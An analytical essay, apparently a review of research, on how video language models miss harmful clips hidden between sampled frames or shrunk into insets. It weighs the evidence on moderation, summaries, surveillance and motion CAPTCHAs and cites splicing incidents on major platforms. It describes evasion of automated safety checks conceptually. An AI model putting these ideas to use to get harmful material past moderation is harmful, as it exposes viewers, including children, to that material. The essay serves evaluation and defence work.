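Aliasing changes the apparent speed of a signal but not its strength, so Cao and colleagues are wrong to say that it dampens the abrupt signal created when a harmful frame differs sharply from its neighbours. A harmful frame that the sampler selects reaches the encoder at full contrast. A low-pass filter would dampen the signal, but the supposed weakness is that there is no such filter.

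Their account of the corner inset has a similar difficulty. They describe token compression as a low-pass filter that blurs small, sharp details. If they are right, the inset disappears because the system smooths too much, though across space rather than time.

Two results from Zhu and colleagues support this reading. Removing compression more than doubled the detection rate on insets and overlays, although the sampler selected the same number of frames. Zhu and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in detection rates across their 825 combinations came from each factor:

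| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which model | 25.4% |
| Category of harm | 9.4% |
| Type of attack | 7.9% |
| Which defence | 3.1% |
| Combined effects of these factors, and the remainder | 54.2% |

The type of attack determines whether harmful material appears in a few sampled frames or in all of them. If missing frames were the main obstacle, one would expect the attack type to matter more than it did. This result is only suggestive, because every video had already deceived the model and none of the defences could restore a skipped frame.

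The premise does hold for a narrow group of videos, such as those in the 2017 attack and the video that alternates between two pictures. Even for these videos, the missing filter is only one way to describe the fault, because sampling frames at independent random times would also have solved the problem.

A defender of the argument could use "anti-aliasing" more loosely to mean any guarantee that the selected frames represent the skipped ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend such guarantees, along with preserving small details during compression, giving visual evidence more weight in the language model, and adding a check that triggers a second look when the system has probably discarded something important. These recommendations are sensible, but averaging frames would accomplish almost none of them.

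### Who relies on the answer

According to Cao and colleagues, the people who skim a video and trust its summary include students, professionals and content moderators. This is plausible, but the study does not measure how often people rely on summaries or what happens when they do.

A summary that omits hidden violence may do no direct harm to someone who reads it and never plays the video. Harm comes if the reader relies on the summary when deciding, for example, to show the video to a class or forward it to a child. An attacker would have to expect such a decision and benefit from it.

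Moderation gives the premise more support, because a platform may publish an upload before any employee has watched it. The people at risk are then the viewers, who never see the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that a human moderator would notice the violation immediately. The attack therefore works only where the model's error keeps the video away from a moderator.

The harm from a false "no" therefore depends largely on how a service uses the answer. If the service publishes every video that gets a "no", a false "no" is enough to get a video published. If it uses the model only to choose which videos reviewers see first, reviewers will still see the video, as they would have without the model, provided they eventually work through the rest.

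### What other checks might catch

Large platforms combine automated classifiers with user reports, human reviewers and hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. Smaller sites can buy some of these checks. For instance, Amazon's Rekognition service analyses stored video and returns labels for unsafe content and the times it appears. Customers can also choose the sampling gap themselves by extracting frames and submitting them as separate images.

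Each of these checks misses different material. Hash matching detects only material that someone has already catalogued, and a fingerprint of a whole file may not match when the prohibited part lasts four seconds. Cao and colleagues took their harmful clips from public research collections, YouTube and Pornhub, so a platform that held fingerprints of those clips might have caught some. Analysing the soundtrack helps if the inserted clip has its own sound, but an uploader can keep the original soundtrack running. Users can report the material only after someone has seen it.

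A second classifier adds no protection against omission if it shares a sampler with the first, because two classifiers that examine the same 16 frames both miss whatever falls between those frames. Starting each classifier's sampling at its own random time would help, as repeated viewings do.

The hidden-clip experiments do not test any of this. The researchers asked one model one question about each video, so a high omission rate shows how badly that check performs on its own but does not show how many such videos a platform would publish.

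YouTube estimates what its whole system misses by having reviewers rate a random sample of the videos people watched. In 2022 it estimated that about 0.1% of views, out of a very large total, went to rule-breaking videos. This figure covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many of these videos contained inserted clips or why the checks missed them.

### Spliced videos on real platforms

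People splice disturbing clips into ordinary videos. In February 2019, Free Hess, a paediatrician in Florida, drew attention to a cartoon-style video on YouTube that contained a few seconds of a man giving advice on self-harm. Another parent had found a similar insertion on YouTube Kids the year before. YouTube removed the videos and said it relied on user reports and automated detection.

These uploads look very much like the frame-replacement attack, but the reports do not show that frame sampling let them through. The clips lasted several seconds, so a system sampling one frame per second would have received several frames of each, showing a man talking and gesturing. The harm was mostly in his words, which an image-only classifier could not have detected at any frame rate. YouTube's checks may also have flagged the videos too weakly to trigger a review, or not looked for this kind of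 content at all.

Uploaders have also altered videos to get past automated checks. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook reported that it had removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. The other 300,000 or so got past the first check. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the sound as well, because screen recordings were harder to recognise from the picture.

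In September 2020, a TikTok executive told British MPs about people who repeatedly uploaded a video of a suicide after splicing and cutting it in different ways. The splicing was clearly a means of evasion, and its most obvious target was the system that recognised copies of a known video. An altered copy can defeat such a system even if it compares every frame.

Only the platforms' own records could establish that sampling caused an incident like these. They would have to show that the selected frames included none of the disturbing clip, or that the check reached a different decision on the same video when its sampling times were shifted.

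### A structural flaw or a set of benchmarks

Cao and colleagues call the weakness structural because it comes from design choices that many models share. Their case is reasonable, since the same simple insertions worked on five models with different designs, which points to a common problem. One of the five, ShareGPT4Video, selects frames by their content. Cao and colleagues conclude from its failure that the small number of frames matters more than how the sampler chooses them. That does not follow, because the model may have received harmful frames and ignored them.

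Another view is that the whole literature consists of perception tests with no demonstrated victim. This is plainly true of the tests that use videos of moving noise and cut-up scenes, in which nobody tries to hide anything harmful. The hidden-clip studies do describe an attacker, but they tested only openly available models, in isolation. In MITRE's terms, they provide evidence of a type of weakness but don't identify a vulnerability in a named service.

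The 2017 attack on Google's labeller comes closest to filling that gap, since it reliably changed the output of a live commercial product. The product described the contents of videos, so under the criterion Google published in 2023, the error would qualify only if someone used those descriptions as a security control.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that no service should publish an upload solely because one of the tested models answered "no." Developers can reject a check that misses more than nine in ten inserted clips without waiting for someone to be harmed. Showing that an uploader could get such a clip past a particular platform requires a different kind of evidence.

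With a platform's cooperation, researchers could test whether its frame sampler lets prohibited clips through. They would first confirm that the complete service blocks a clip uploaded alone, then submit the same clip inside a longer video. If the service published the longer video, they could check a log of the selected frames to see whether the sampler had missed the clip or a later stage had failed to flag it.

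### The same gap in four uses

How much the disagreement between people and models matters depends on who controls the video and who acts on the answer:

| Use | Who could exploit the gap | Possible result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | An uploader of prohibited material | Viewers see the material | High omission rates in open models tested alone |
| Summarisation | Someone who wants a video to seem harmless | A reader trusts or shares it | Mostly direct questions, with few tests of summaries |
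| Surveillance | A person in front of the camera | An event goes unreported | Tests of lamps and cameras, none with a video language model |
| Human verification | Nobody, as long as bots cannot close the gap | The site keeps bots out | People far ahead of the agents tested |

An attacker has much less control over surveillance footage than over a video submitted for moderation. A burglar cannot replace four seconds of the recording with other footage, and usually cannot tell when the system samples. Someone who could edit the stored file would have little reason to hide an event between sampled frames, since they could cut it out. A camera system that takes one frame every ten seconds may well miss a quick theft. That failure is a capability limit in NIST's sense unless the thief planned around the sampling, though it can still be a good reason not to buy the system.

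The roles are reversed in human verification, where the website makes the video and the attacker runs the model. Zhang and colleagues used this reversal to build a motion CAPTCHA. People solved almost all of its puzzles, while the models in the browser tests did little better than chance.

The reversal also changes which side can adapt. An uploader can design a video around a moderation system's sampling rule. With a CAPTCHA, the website must commit to a design, and the attacker can respond by sampling more frames or calculating the motion with a separate program. Zhang and colleagues call motion perception a robust foundation for telling people from machines, but they also say they do not claim that machines will always be incapable of it, which is easier to defend.

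Even an agent that perceives nothing sometimes solves a puzzle, because each has only six possible answers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agent based on Qwen3.5-Plus attempted all 600 puzzles for $1.52 and solved 14.8% of them, or less than two cents per success. The one based on GPT-5.4 cost $57.06 and solved 16.8%, or about 56 cents per success. A program that clicked answers at random would have solved about as many for almost no money.

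A website could make guessing harder by requiring three correct answers in a row. If the attempts were independent, random guessing would succeed once in 216 tries, while people who solve 99.6% of single puzzles would pass about 98.8% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts would also help.

Some people cannot see the video or cannot perceive motion well, so the site would also need to offer them a different test. Zhang and colleagues note that websites typically offer an audio puzzle as the alternative. A bot could choose the audio puzzle too, and the motion test would then protect the site no better than the audio puzzle does.
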